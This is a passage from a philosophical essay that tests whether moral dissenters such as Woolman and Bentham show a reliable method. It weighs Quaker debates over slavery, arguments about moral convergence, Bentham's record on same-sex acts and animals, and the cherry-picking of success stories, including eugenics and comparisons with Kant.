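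Kitcher (2012) later explained, in *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments*, why he did not call this a discovery. Even if Woolman felt empathy for a slave, Kitcher wrote, the emotion "does not come with its progressive moral character clearly labeled." A slaveholder might feel just as strongly for a neighbour who was about to lose valuable property. Kitcher thinks only shared deliberation can show which feeling is an improvement.

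Rottschaefer (2012), in *The Moral Realism of Pragmatic Naturalism*, defends the realist side. He agrees that feeling for a slave's suffering is not enough to establish that slavery is wrong. But he suggests that Woolman, through his unease, may have detected the same observable signs of harm that people already recognised in other cases. Rottschaefer imagines the reasoning that might follow: if anyone treated free people like this, we would see a moral problem, so is it also a problem when the victims are slaves? He offers this as a guess about what happened, which evidence could confirm or refute.

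The Germantown protest is some evidence that Quakers did reason like this, since it compared the slave trade with the capture of Europeans by Turks. It also supports Kitcher, because it put the central argument in writing 54 years before Woolman wrote his bill of sale. Woolman was therefore not the first to discover that slavery breaks the Golden Rule. He may never have seen the protest, but he grew up among Quakers who had argued about slavery for decades.

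Kitcher and Rottschaefer both accept that Woolman felt uneasy about something real, the sale of a woman, but they disagree about whether there was also a moral fact for his unease to detect. The bill of sale episode cannot settle that disagreement. Woolman's writing about Native Americans shows more about how his mind changed. In his 1754 essay, he counted among God's blessings that "The natives are gone from before us" and that the settlers held the land in peace. In June 1763, on his way to visit a Native town in northern Pennsylvania, he recorded a very different view in *Journal of John Woolman*. He wrote that the English had acquired the good land near the sea partly for "trifling considerations" and partly by "superior force". Native hunters now had to carry their furs over mountains and swamps to trade, and traders cheated them by paying in rum. As he thought of them and of the slaves,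 he wrote, "love filled my heart toward all mankind".

This passage contains no new moral principle, because Woolman already believed in 1754 that Christians should deal justly with everyone. After 1754 he learned more about the Munsee people by talking with Papunhank, one of their leaders, and seeing where the settlers had driven them. Kitcher seems to be right that sympathy was reaching new people, but "sensitivity" leaves out how much Woolman had learned about their situation.

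A third reading fits the passage better. According to *John Woolman and Ethical Progress in Kitcher's Pragmatic Naturalism*, Woolman made personal discoveries about moral psychology that informed and motivated his work, whether or not independent moral truths exist. The journal contains at least one such claim, that luxury and covetousness lead people into oppression and war. This claim concerns what makes decent people do harm, and it can be true or false even if Kitcher's theory of ethics is correct.

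The passage also shows that Woolman's way of reasoning worked on more than one question. He applied it first to slavery and then to the taking of Native land, and in England in 1772 he refused to travel by stagecoach because drivers were working horses to death and making post boys ride through winter nights. Later opinion has moved towards him on all three issues. However, he apparently did nothing further about the land after concluding that the settlers had wronged the Native people.

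### Why most Quakers disagreed for so long

Woolman's Quaker opponents read the same Bible and professed the same beliefs as he did. George Fox, the movement's founder, preached that Christ had died for Black people and Native Americans as well as whites. According to the article *George Fox*, he urged humane treatment of slaves and respect for their marriages. He also recommended freeing them after a term of years, but he did not call for abolition. William Penn, the Quaker founder of Pennsylvania, told his steward in 1685 to buy slaves rather than hire indentured servants, because he could keep slaves for life.

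According to Friends General Conference, a Quaker association, the historian Thomas Drake divided Quakers of the 1700s into four groups by their views on slavery. Most accepted it "without much qualm or question." Some felt perplexed but did nothing, while others agreed with Fox that owners should be kind and give their slaves a Christian education. Only a "sensitive few" had deeper doubts.

Soderlund writes that most of the men who led the Yearly Meeting in the 1730s were wealthy and that many of them owned slaves. Opponents of slavery did not take control of the meeting until the early 1750s.

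| Year | What critics of slavery asked for | What the Yearly Meeting did |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | Germantown: an end to the traffic in slaves | Declined to give a judgement |
| 1696 | Morgan and William Southeby: a ban on owning and importing slaves | Advised members not to encourage imports |
| 1712 | The Chester meeting: a stop to buying imported slaves | Asked the London Yearly Meeting for advice |
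| 1715 | Chester: action against members who still traded | Repeated the advice of 1696 and told members not to judge one another |
| 1716 | Chester: a ban on buying imported slaves | Asked members to avoid it, as "only caution and not Censure" |
| 1738 | Lay: an end to slaveholding | Repudiated his book |
| 1754 | Woolman and his allies: an end to slaveholding among Quakers | Issued a letter condemning slavery |
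| 1758 | The same | Condemned slaveholding, acted against members who bought slaves, and sent Woolman and others to visit owners |
| 1774–1776 | The same | Banned members from buying, selling and finally holding slaves |

Friends Journal's *Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, 1758* (1958) describes the 1758 meeting as the first time an organised Christian body both condemned slaveowning and took decisive steps to end it among its members. The ban on holding slaves did not come for another 18 years.

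Part of the delay came from the way Quakers made decisions. They acted only on a "sense of the meeting", a general agreement that they took to reflect God's will, so a determined minority could block a change. In 1729, when Chester proposed further limits on buying slaves, two of the regional meetings in New Jersey agreed, but one monthly meeting, Chesterfield, kept a third from agreeing, and the proposal failed. Until 1753 the Quaker overseers of the press also refused to approve any writing against slavery, and members who published without permission risked expulsion. Quakers in Rhode Island disowned John Farmer, a visiting English preacher, because he would not stop calling for emancipation, and the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting upheld the condemnation of his writings in 1718.

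Procedure cannot explain why so many members wanted to keep their slaves. Some had reasoned from Quaker beliefs that slaveholding was acceptable. Soderlund reports that they took equality before God to mean that everyone could receive God's light, which implied nothing about who should be free on earth. This is direct evidence against reasoning from Quaker beliefs as a method, since these members used it sincerely, as far as anyone can tell, and got the wrong answer.

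Other Quakers reached the right answer but did not act on it. When the Philadelphia meeting asked London for advice, the London Quakers admitted in 1713 that the slave trade violated the Golden Rule, but still refused to forbid members from taking part. Brown thinks it is normal for people to hold a value without acting on it. He compares slavery with eating meat, which he thinks most people know to be cruel but do anyway. This kind of failure means that teaching people to reason well may change their behaviour very little, though it doesn't show that their reasoning was unreliable.

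A fair test of the Golden Rule as a method has to include everyone who tried to apply it to slavery, and for most of these 88 years the majority of Quakers either concluded that slavery was permissible or never seriously asked. An admirer of the Quakers might object that slaveholders weren't using the method because they never honestly put themselves in the slave's place, which may be true of many of them. But if only the people who reached the right answer count as having used the method, it can never fail, and its successes are no evidence for it.

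The Golden Rule also has a limit even when people use it honestly, because they can imagine what they would want in someone else's position without speaking to that person. Brown says that none of the abolitionists really asked enslaved people what they wanted. Even Benezet, who came closest, did not write about it. Nearly all of them expected freed people to go on working much as before, and many who condemned slavery continued to think Black people inferior.

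In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Brown explains that many Quakers in the 1750s feared they had become less devout than their grandparents and too much like their neighbours. Giving up slaves became a way to show what it meant to be a Quaker. The reformers mostly used arguments that the Germantown protesters had already made, but these arguments now served a purpose that mattered to members who had ignored them before.

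It also helped that Pennsylvania could do without slavery. Brown estimates that slaves made up about 5 to 10 per cent of the population in most of the northern colonies, and slaves there did the same work as poor whites. Barbados, where sugar planters depended entirely on slaves, had many Quakers in the late 17th century, and Fox had preached to them in person. A few of them objected to slavery, but others soon silenced them, and the Quakers of Barbados never became significant abolitionists. Brown does not think that economic dependence explains everything, but the contrast suggests that the Quaker way of reasoning worked best where doing the right thing did not threaten people's livelihoods.

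## When a dissenter counts as having been right

Almost everyone now agrees with Woolman about slavery, and many countries now accept Bentham's view of sex between men. This agreement makes both men look far-sighted. But the track record argument assumes that they were right, and "right" can mean three different things.

People who say a dissenter was right may mean only that most people later agreed. This is vindication, and a historian can establish it from laws and surveys. They may mean that people would agree if they had fuller information and thought the matter through, whether or not they ever do. Or they may mean that the dissenter's claim is true whatever anyone thinks of it.

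If vindication is all that counts, the track record argument supports only a prediction that people who use Bentham's harm test will tend to hold views that later generations share. That might matter to a politician who wants to be remembered well, but it gives other people little reason to adopt the views, because later generations can be wrong. European states began conquering overseas colonies on a large scale in the 15th century, and someone who had argued for colonies before then would have had an excellent record by 1750.

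Agreement after reflection matters to more people, because anyone who expects to accept a conclusion after more thought has a reason to take it seriously now. But the historical record shows this kind of agreement only if people came to agree with the dissenter through information and reflection, not habit or social pressure.

If "right" means true, the argument supports its strongest conclusion, that the dissenters' method detects moral truths. But anyone who uses the argument this way also needs some reason to think that reflection, or history, leads people towards those truths.

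### The calibration problem

Someone who doubts Bentham's moral judgement can compare it only with other moral judgements, usually their own. Sarah McGrath, a Princeton philosopher who works on moral knowledge, described this difficulty in Pierson and Gibert's podcast interview *Sarah McGrath*. Anyone can test a weather app by going outside, and a customer who knows nothing about shoemaking can tell which cobbler's shoes last. McGrath asked what the equivalent test would be for Peter Singer and Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher in Kant's tradition, who reach different answers from different theories. We would have to decide which of them is more reliable by using our own moral judgement, which isn't an independent check.

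Pierson pointed out that, as a consequence, someone with bad moral judgement will pick experts who share their mistakes, whereas someone with a terrible sense of direction can still find a good guide. A slaveholder who tried the track record argument in 1750 would have rated the most consistent defenders of slavery highly.

Singer once proposed signs of moral expertise that don't depend on agreeing with the expert's conclusions, such as logical skill, knowledge of the main ethical theories and time to reflect. McGrath replied that an attentive undergraduate could meet Singer's criteria. Philosophy professors fully meet them and still disagree about many moral questions.

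She thinks people do have some evidence. Unrest in a society, for example, may be a sign of injustice. She has also suggested a test based on past disagreements. If one friend has often disagreed with another about moral questions and, after more thought or experience, has usually come to agree, the first may reasonably expect the second to be right where they still disagree.

This test has some force because the person who changed their mind started out disagreeing with the dissenter. But nobody alive today started out disagreeing with Woolman and came to agree with him, because people now learn as children that slavery is wrong. The change happened only across whole societies, over several generations, and a society's views can change for reasons that have little to do with reflection.

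When Pierson raised the utilitarians' record with her, McGrath agreed that being ahead on so many issues counts in favour of their view, though she wanted to compare the record of Kantians and virtue ethicists. She can say this consistently because she already believes that the utilitarians were right on those issues. Their record is evidence about their method only for someone who shares that belief.

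It doesn't help much that slavery now seems obviously wrong. In a review of McGrath's book *Moral Knowledge* that shares its title, Phillips (2020) quotes her observation that the claim that slavery is unjust would once have seemed obviously false to countless people who understood it perfectly well. Phillips thinks that more basic claims do better, such as the claim that an action's causing pain is a reason not to do it. It would be hard to show that large numbers of people ever found this obviously false.

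We can partly avoid this problem by checking dissenters' arguments against claims their opponents already accepted. Slaveholding Quakers professed the Golden Rule, and Montesquieu and Voltaire alleged that sex between men caused harm, which is a factual question. When a dissenter shows that the common view depends on a factual mistake or an exception nobody can justify, a later reader can see who had the better argument without relying on modern moral opinion.

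Exposing an opponent's inconsistency doesn't show that a dissenter was right, because the opponent can resolve it by giving up either belief. A slaveholder could have rejected the Golden Rule instead of slavery. This test is even weaker for animals, because Bentham's contemporaries could consistently admit that animals felt pain and deny that it mattered much.

### Progress and the passage of time

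Readers of Karnofsky's *Future-proof ethics* similarly objected that later generations will condemn us just as we condemn our ancestors, and that calling the change progress only judges the past by today's standards. Karnofsky replied in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time* that by progress he means changes the reader regards as improvements, not whatever changes happen to occur. A reader might regard a change as an improvement because it comes closer to an objective truth or because it results from better knowledge and reasoning.

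He compares morality with art. He believes that taste in art is subjective, but that some taste is still better than others and that his own could improve. He expects most readers, including those who call morality just a matter of taste, to admit that the growing acceptance of homosexuality looks like real progress. He doesn't think he could persuade someone who sees it as a random change, because the disagreement would be too deep.

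Karnofsky is a quasi-realist, so he needs only agreement after reflection, but his reply does not solve the calibration problem. The reader decides which changes count as progress and the dissenters then get credit for anticipating them, so their record measures how often they agreed with the reader. That record should still interest the reader, because the dissenters reached these views in spite of their culture, whereas the reader learned them from the surrounding culture.

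Karnofsky's position also depends on reflection being able to correct bad starting points. On the most common account, people reflect by adjusting their general principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium. McGrath objects, in Phillips's summary, that someone who starts out convinced that morality requires occasional random killing could complete this process and still have no justification for the resulting views.

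Phillips answers that the standard applies to a society's reasoning over time and not to one person's. If the considered judgements a society starts from happen to be wrong, he thinks that is bad luck, and its members may still be justified in their beliefs. But a justified belief can be false, and the track record argument works only if the dissenters were right. A society that began by taking slavery for granted might reflect for a long time and still keep it.

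### Convergence as evidence of truth

Michael Huemer, a moral realist, thinks history supplies the missing check. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he argues that societies all over the world have been moving towards liberalism, which he defines broadly as an outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of the individual and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Slavery, once common, is now illegal in every country. No country was democratic by modern standards in 1800, but about half were when Huemer wrote.

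He thinks these changes are too orderly to be accidental. They all fit one outlook, have gone in the same direction for centuries, and have reached nearly every society. If each change had a separate explanation, such as industry making slavery less profitable, it would be a remarkable coincidence that unrelated causes were also winning votes for women and making war seem less glorious. If liberalism is true, and people have even a weak ability to recognise moral truths, we should expect moral views to converge. Similarly, astronomers in Egypt and Japan now agree about the age of the Earth, though earlier societies had very different accounts of where it came from.

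Huemer supposes that early moral dissenters are a little less biased than their neighbours and notice some of their society's errors, but that hardly anyone gets far from the opinions they grew up with. John Locke argued that it was wrong to persecute people of other religions, but in the same work refused to tolerate atheists. Once people accepted Locke's position, a later generation could extend it. Bentham fits the pattern, since he objected to cruelty to animals but not to slaughter.

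If Huemer is right, later acceptance of a dissenter's view is good evidence that the view is true, at least when that acceptance is worldwide and lasting. His account also implies that dissenters are usually only somewhat closer to the truth than the people around them. Someone who adopts Bentham's method today should therefore expect it to correct only a few of our errors.

### Self-interest, wealth and drift

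Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, describes causes that would have produced the same convergence whether or not liberalism is true. One is self-interest. Most people dislike being abused by the powerful or living in fear of violence, so they demand better treatment whenever they have a chance of getting it. Rulers with armies can resist these demands for a long time, so the change has been slow.

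The other cause is empathy. As societies grow richer and suppress violence more effectively, people become more sensitive to violence and find it easier to feel for others. A realist might say that empathy is how we perceive that slavery is wrong. Cofnas replies that evolutionary biologists already explain empathy by the advantages of caring for relatives and trading favours, without appealing to moral truth.

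Some of Cofnas's best evidence comes from revolutions. The men who led the French Revolution proclaimed liberty and equality, then refused both to women. In Massachusetts in 1780, an enslaved woman called Bett, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard a public reading of a constitution that declared all men free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. Cofnas asks why revolutionaries applied equality only to themselves if they had really recognised a truth about it. Huemer could answer that reformers, like Locke, recognise only part of the truth. But it is suspicious that the part they recognised so often benefited them.

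Cofnas concludes only that convergence favours neither realism nor its rivals. His explanation also accounts for the change in public opinion better than it accounts for the dissenters' views. Woolman was never a slave and had nothing obvious to gain from abolition, so self-interest cannot explain why he took up the cause, although empathy might. The explanation still weakens the track record argument, because if opinion tends to move towards groups that gain the power to press their claims, anyone who sided with those groups early will later look right, whether or not they were.

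Huemer's appeal to coincidence can also be challenged. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, argues that the liberal trends influenced one another, so their occurring together needs no special explanation. He adds that societies with similar technologies and economies face similar problems, and that people extend concern to outsiders partly by reasoning from consistency. Someone who respects the interests of their own group, and can find no relevant difference between its members and everyone else, will come to respect outsiders' interests too. For Huemer, seeing that there is no relevant difference is itself an intuition of a moral truth.

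The Germantown protesters argued from a rule their readers shared when they wrote that the Golden Rule makes no difference of colour. Everyone in this debate can accept that they reasoned well from it. The dispute is over whether they also detected something that would have been true even if nobody had held the rule. A person can doubt that they did and still believe in moral progress. Sauer's *Moral Teleology*, for example, defends the reality of moral progress but denies that moral realism can account for it.

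The economist Robin Hanson raises a different objection in *Testing Moral Progress*, his reply to Huemer. He points out that when people learn rationally, nobody can predict which way their estimates will move next, because if they could foresee that new evidence would raise an estimate, they would raise it now. A steady trend in one direction therefore suggests a cause other than rational learning, and Hanson proposes wealth. National values vary along two main dimensions. One of these correlates strongly and positively with average national wealth, and countries move up it as they grow richer.

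The point about learning shouldn't worry Huemer much, because he never claimed that most people learn rationally. People who correct their biases slowly will produce a steady trend even if they are moving towards the truth. The point about wealth is more serious, because it offers a single cause for changes that he thought would otherwise need many causes. Huemer objected that the rich and secure aristocrats of the past were not liberal at all. But the pattern Hanson describes holds between nations, and within a nation people with more liberal values are no richer on average.

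Hanson has since become more pessimistic. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as saying that human culture improves through a kind of natural selection, which needs enough variety among cultures and enough pressure on the ones that work badly. In a 2024 talk, summarised in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, he argued that both have declined because the world now has far fewer separate cultures and less famine and war to select among them, so values can drift unchecked in harmful directions. He also compares moral change to fashion, and observes in *Beware Moral Fashion* that fashions flourish where people struggle to judge how much each consideration should count.

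On this view, an early moral dissenter may just be an early follower of a fashion. The argument from convergence is also weaker, because if the world has become something like one large culture, agreement among nearly 200 countries may be much closer to one independent result than to 200. But Hanson judges values by whether they help a civilisation survive and grow. A value could be bad for survival and still be correct, so even if he is right about drift, it doesn't follow that the values we have drifted into are mistaken.

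Researchers could test whether values change at random. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, suggests scoring many societies, over centuries or millennia, on values such as racial equality and sexual purity. If values change at random, societies should leave any position about as easily as they arrived at it. If values tend to improve, societies should gradually approach certain positions, even if they start with very different values, and seldom leave them for long.

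Such a survey would be difficult to do well, but it could show that moral change is not just random drift. It could not decide between Huemer and Cofnas, since the scores would look the same whether societies moved toward a position because it is correct, because it suits most of their people, or because growing wealth made it easier to adopt.

### Where concern has narrowed

Huemer writes that it is hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved away from liberalism. In *The Narrowing Circle*, the essayist Gwern replies to the related idea that people keep extending moral concern to more kinds of beings. In ancient societies, a large share of people's obligations were to gods, spirits and sacred places, and modern ethics has dropped nearly all of them. Gwern thinks believers in an expanding circle of concern assume their conclusion, since they call every expansion progress and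 define the losses so that they don't count. *the moral circle is not a circle* lists further losses. People now forget their ancestors' names, stop performing rituals for them and even dig them up, and ties to family, tribe and country have weakened.

The case of the gods is fairly easy. People stopped making sacrifices to river spirits mostly because they stopped believing the spirits existed, which is a change of mind about a fact. Ancestors are harder, because they certainly existed and had wishes about what would happen after their deaths. Whether ignoring those wishes wrongs them is a moral question, and modern societies have largely decided, without much argument, that it doesn't.

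If the dissenters' method was just to include more beings, its record is worse than it looks, because that rule would also have required people to keep honouring the ancestors. Bentham's test, whether a being can suffer, has a better record. It explains why concern should extend to slaves and animals but no longer to gods and the dead, who do not suffer if gods don't exist and death ends experience. Someone who still believes in duties to the dead will consider their exclusion an error.

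### Bentham's two causes today

A dissenter can lose vindication as well as gain it, as laws against consensual same-sex acts show. In 2025, roughly 65 of the 193 members of the United Nations still criminalized these acts, and a few allowed the death penalty. India's Supreme Court struck down the ban there in 2018, and Singapore's parliament repealed its own in 2022. But Uganda introduced the death penalty for some cases in 2023, and Burkina Faso criminalized same-sex acts for the first time in 2025. In Trinidad and Tobago, a court struck down the ban in 2018 and an appeal court restored it in 2025.

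Bentham's bold claim was about punishment, so the law is the right place to look for agreement with him. A country that stops punishing these acts has accepted his claim, even if most of its citizens still disapprove of them. By that measure, about two thirds of countries agree with him. But countries did not reach their positions independently. Many of the surviving bans descend from the English law that Bentham was attacking, which Britain carried to its colonies, and many of the repeals followed examples set elsewhere.

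How opinion changed also matters. McGrath believes that American views of same-sex couples shifted so quickly in the 1990s largely because public figures whom people already loved came out as gay. Hardly anyone examined the alleged harms one by one, as Bentham had. But admirers of those figures did learn something true about what gay people were like, so their change of mind has a better claim than a change in fashion to have come from fuller information.

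Agreement with Bentham about animals is easier to find in what people write than in what they do. Leach, Kitchin and Sutton (2023), in *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment*, studied English texts from the 1830s to the 1990s. They used a technique that places words close together if they appear in similar contexts, and measured whether 84 words for people, animals and parts of nature lay closer to words like "compassion" or to words like "apathy". All three groups became more closely associated with concern over time. However, the animal words range from "dog" and "lion" to "pig" and "chicken", so pets and wildlife may account for much of that group's rise.

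Legislators have adopted similar language. The European Union's treaties describe animals as sentient beings, and a British act of 2022 requires a committee to consider how government policy affects their welfare. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, around ten times as many as in the early 1960s. Most of them are chickens. By common estimates, roughly three quarters of farmed land animals live in intensive systems, where producers keep large numbers in close confinement.

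*the moral circle is not a circle* suggests that the rise of factory farming since Bentham's day probably did not shrink the circle of concern in the West, because farmed animals were already well outside it. The industry grew without meeting much resistance.

Anyone calculating Bentham's hit rate has to score each of his claims about animals separately. Many countries have accepted that wanton cruelty should be a crime, and he deserves credit for that. In practice, they have not accepted that an animal's suffering matters however people use the animal. Bentham's claim that eating animals leaves them no worse off was doubtful in 1789 and is much harder to believe of a hen that spends her life in a cage. If he had applied his own test to a modern poultry shed, he would have found it hard not to condemn it.

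Cofnas's explanation of moral change implies that gay people, who can organise and vote, will gain far more than chickens. He acknowledges that concern for animals has grown even though they cannot protest. That leaves empathy as the explanation, but so far it has not been strong enough to change what most people eat. Huemer could say that societies are still approaching the truth about animals, as they once were about slavery. If he is right, farming practices should eventually follow the change in language, even at some cost to consumers. Cofnas's account gives little reason to expect this unless meat produced without the suffering becomes about as cheap as current meat.

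## The cherry-picking objection

Bentham's and Woolman's admirers picked them out after their views had become widely accepted. This makes it hard to assume the second premise of the track record argument, that their successes are not a selected sample.

Selection can occur at three points. Only some dissenters become famous. Admirers then quote the famous dissenters' best claims and leave out the rest. Finally, admirers choose a rival to compare with these dissenters, and can pick one whose worst claims are easy to find.

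### Which dissenters people remember

MacAskill's and Markovits's examples do not include James Fitzjames Stephen (1829–1894), an English judge whose father drafted the 1833 act that abolished slavery in most of the British Empire. Stephen came to utilitarianism through Bentham, according to Stuart Warner's foreword, *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty* (Liberty Fund, 1993). He then wrote a book against Mill, *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873).

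Mill held that society may coerce a person only to prevent harm to others. Stephen thought this much too simple. He valued liberty for what it did for the well-being of society, and wanted legislators to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of compulsion in each case. He also believed that men had more strength, "greater intellectual force" and "greater vigour of character" than women. He therefore argued that the law of marriage should treat the sexes differently, and that women were better off for it.

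*Mr. Mill on the Subjection of Women* (2017), a blog's transcription of an 1869 review that it attributes to Stephen, gives more of the reasoning. The reviewer starts from a principle Bentham would have accepted, that every law should be judged by whether it serves the public interest. The reviewer then argues that men are stronger, and that a law that ignores a permanent difference in strength will not last. The stronger party will assert himself anyway, and more violently than if the law had recognised and limited his power. On whether women objected, the reviewer says that slaves had shown their hatred of slavery by conspiring and rebelling, whereas the movement for women's rights amounted to "a few ladies in England and America" holding meetings.

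The reviewer's argument is about who suffers, and its main error is factual. Mill had already explained that women did not rebel because each was watched by the man who had power over her, could not easily organize with other women, and risked losing whatever comforts she had. The reviewer quotes this explanation but still treats the lack of rebellion as a sign that women were content.

Stephen's opinion of women was the common one in 1873, so it was not a bold claim and does not lower anyone's hit rate. But his case shows that the hit rate leaves out the occasions when a method's users agreed with a mistaken majority. If most users did so, and only a few dissented correctly as Bentham did, the method could have an excellent hit rate and still help the average user very little.

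An admirer of utilitarianism might answer that Stephen wasn't really a utilitarian. In a single review in June 1873, The Spectator called him a utilitarian of Bentham's own school and then objected that his position was not utilitarianism in any sense. Stephen had proposed to replace the greatest happiness with "the widest possible extension of the ideal of life" held by whoever sets the standard. He had also written that he hated cruel and grossly sensual people and had no wish to make them happy, which is hard to reconcile with counting everyone's well-being equally.

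If we exclude Stephen because he wasn't a pure utilitarian, we might have to exclude Mill too. Henry Sidgwick, the leading utilitarian of the next generation, mostly disliked Stephen's book, but in *Review of Fitzjames Stephen, Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* he granted that it had found the right arguments against *On Liberty*. Sidgwick thought Mill seemed to forget the limits of the utilitarian method in *On Liberty* by trying to lay down absolute practical maxims. Yet Mill's defence of liberty is one of the successes for which utilitarianism gets most credit.

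Excluding Stephen is easier to justify if the argument is about Bentham's harm test rather than utilitarianism. The test requires discounting other people's disgust, whereas Stephen, as Liberty Fund quotes him, called the habit of viewing certain conduct "with aversion" the essence of morality. This reason for excluding him doesn't depend on whether his conclusions were right.

### Dissenting causes that failed

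Some bold moral claims won acceptance for a time and then lost it. In the 19th century, American temperance campaigners set out to ban alcohol in a heavy-drinking country. They could point to the wives and children of drunkards, who suffered from beatings and lost wages. Many of the campaigners were also abolitionists. William Lloyd Garrison edited a temperance newspaper before he founded *The Liberator*, the best-known American paper against slavery. The campaigners eventually won a constitutional amendment, which took effect in 1920, but the country repealed it in 1933 after years of smuggling, gang violence and widespread disobedience. Today people remember Garrison for opposing slavery. A fair count of dissenters' successes and failures would have to include both causes, and it would credit Mill for opposing prohibition in *On Liberty*.

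Eugenics is a more troubling case because its supporters thought of themselves as far-sighted and scientific. Francis Galton, the English scientist who coined the word in 1883, argued that people inherit talent and character much as racehorses inherit speed. His followers observed that poor families had more children than rich ones, and believed that charity and medicine were keeping alive many who would once have died young. They inferred that average ability would fall and later generations would suffer. Preventing a birth seemed to them a small harm by comparison. They therefore wanted the people they called unfit to have fewer children, and many came to support forcing them to.

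In 1927 the United States Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that allowed the state to sterilise people it considered feeble-minded. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that if a state can ask its best citizens to die in war, it can ask a smaller sacrifice of others. He also compared sterilisation with compulsory vaccination. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws.

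Parts of this resemble the harm test. The eugenicists named victims, described a harm and offered what they took to be facts, and they dismissed the public's unease as sentiment. But they gave hardly any weight to what sterilisation did to the people who underwent it, and they got much of the science wrong. They often treated low intelligence as a single inherited defect, and even if it had been one, sterilisation would have worked very slowly. Suppose a condition appears only in people with two copies of a gene variant, and one person in 10,000 has it. Then about one person in 50 carries a single copy without having the condition. If the state sterilised everyone with the condition in every generation, the rate would take about 100 generations to fall to one in 40,000. Reginald Punnett, a Cambridge geneticist, published a calculation of this kind in 1917, ten years before the Supreme Court's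 decision.

How a dissenter scores also depends on the date of scoring. Galton's proposals were unusual when he first made them, but by 1930 many educated people in Britain and America accepted them, and a list of early moral dissenters compiled then might well have included him. Opinion turned decisively against them only after the Nazis sterilised some 400,000 people and then murdered disabled patients.

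### Which claims people quote

Even if the dissenters are chosen fairly, each made many claims, and a list can leave out the embarrassing ones. Markovits's list of Bentham's causes, for example, omits his defence of infanticide. Experimental evidence suggests that people discount such lists much too little, even when they know the lists are one-sided.

Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, asked online participants to bet on which new company was more likely to reach a billion-dollar value, one founded by a college graduate or one founded by a dropout. Before betting, one group saw five very successful companies, each with a founder who had graduated. Another group saw the same companies, each with a different founder, who had dropped out. Both groups read, and had to acknowledge, that there were plenty of counterexamples. People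 who had seen the dropouts were still 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a dropout than people who had seen the graduates. Most participants had medium or high confidence in their bets, and many made up causal explanations, although the experimenters had given them none.

Moral philosophers differ from companies, and most people hold firmer views about ethics than about start-up founders. Still, MacAskill's warning that the sample is small may do less than he hoped to keep the sample from swaying listeners.

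Lifchits and colleagues also point out that the author of a success story chooses which feature to credit. They illustrate this with an imaginary population in which 17 people succeed, six of whom share some feature. An author who picks five of the successes can include four with the feature, which makes it look like the key to success, even though most successful people lack it and it is more common among the failures. Bentham was a utilitarian, but he was also a trained lawyer, had enough money not to need clients, and disliked the Church. Someone who wanted to promote atheism could use most of Markovits's list as well.

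A list of only successes can be informative if it is a representative sample of all successes and the reader knows how common the feature being studied is in the whole population. Lifchits and colleagues derive these conditions from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence. Suppose that 10 per cent of vindicated dissenters reasoned as Bentham did, but only 2 per cent of all dissenters did, whether or not they were vindicated. Then a dissenter who used Bentham's method was five times as likely to be vindicated as the average dissenter. This calculation doesn't require examining each failure, but it does require an estimate of how many dissenters there were and how they reasoned, and the published lists don't help with that.

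### The comparison with Kant

In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, MacAskill readily cited bad claims by Kant. Besides the views on masturbation, organ donation and race described earlier, he mentioned Kant's opinions that women have no place in civil society and that even cutting off one's hair to give to someone else is slightly wrong. Vacchablogga objects that this compares the best views of Bentham and Mill with the worst of Kant's.

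Several of Kant's mistakes were mostly failures to dissent, as was Stephen's later mistake about women. Respectable opinion in 18th-century Europe condemned suicide and masturbation, and Bentham also thought masturbation ruinous. Comparing Bentham's boldest claims with Kant's most conventional ones makes Bentham look better than comparing like with like would.

The claim about organ donation rests on a passage in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) where Kant condemns giving away or selling a tooth for someone else's mouth. Surgeons in his lifetime could not transplant a kidney, but dentists were buying sound teeth from the poor to put in the mouths of the rich. The remark about hair concerns cutting it to sell. Most people today think Kant was wrong to condemn the gift of a body part, but nearly every country now forbids the sale of organs, so a scorer could count the same passage as both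 a miss and a partial hit.

Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795) makes him look much better. It attacks European states for treating a visit to a foreign country as the same thing as conquering it. They had regarded America, the Spice Islands and the Cape as lands without owners, Kant wrote, because they counted the inhabitants as nothing. In India they had brought in troops on the pretext of setting up trading posts, and had caused war, famine and oppression. The essay also condemns slavery and proposes a federation of states to keep the peace. Few of Kant's European contemporaries condemned colonial conquest so broadly, and most of the world came to agree with him after 1945. Mill, by contrast, worked for the East India Company for 35 years and defended its rule. An admirer of Kant who chose colonialism as the test could therefore make the utilitarians' record look worse than Kant's.

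None of this shows that Kant's record was as good as Bentham's. He wrote in favour of a racial hierarchy before he attacked colonialism, and he wrote nothing comparable to Bentham's essay on sodomy. Vacchablogga accepts that a fair comparison might still favour the utilitarians, but adds that Kant's ethics is less precise than utilitarianism and leaves more to judgement, so the prejudices of the time may have had more influence on how people applied it. In that case Kant's theory could be closer to the truth and still have the worse record. His method would still be a poor guide for anyone living among prejudiced people, because it lets in so much prejudice.

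Bentham could also be compared with someone other than Kant. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, argued against slavery in 1781 and for women's right to vote in 1790. He also added the note on same-sex acts to the edition of Voltaire mentioned earlier. He argued from natural rights, which Bentham called nonsense. In the note, he reasoned that sodomy without violence violates nobody's rights, so the criminal law should not cover it. On these three questions, Condorcet did at least as well as Bentham, and he published his views. If MacAskill had chosen Condorcet instead of Kant, the record would not have favoured utilitarianism so clearly.

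### How a perfect record can mislead

Selection can make a poor method look good. Suppose a weak method has many users and a strong one has few, and every user makes five bold claims, which succeed or fail independently.

| | Weak method | Strong method |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 200 |
| Chance that later generations accept a given claim | 20% | 40% |
| Chance that they accept all five of a user's claims | 0.2⁵ = 0.032% | 0.4⁵ = 1.024% |
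| Expected number of users with a perfect record | 3.2 | 2.0 |

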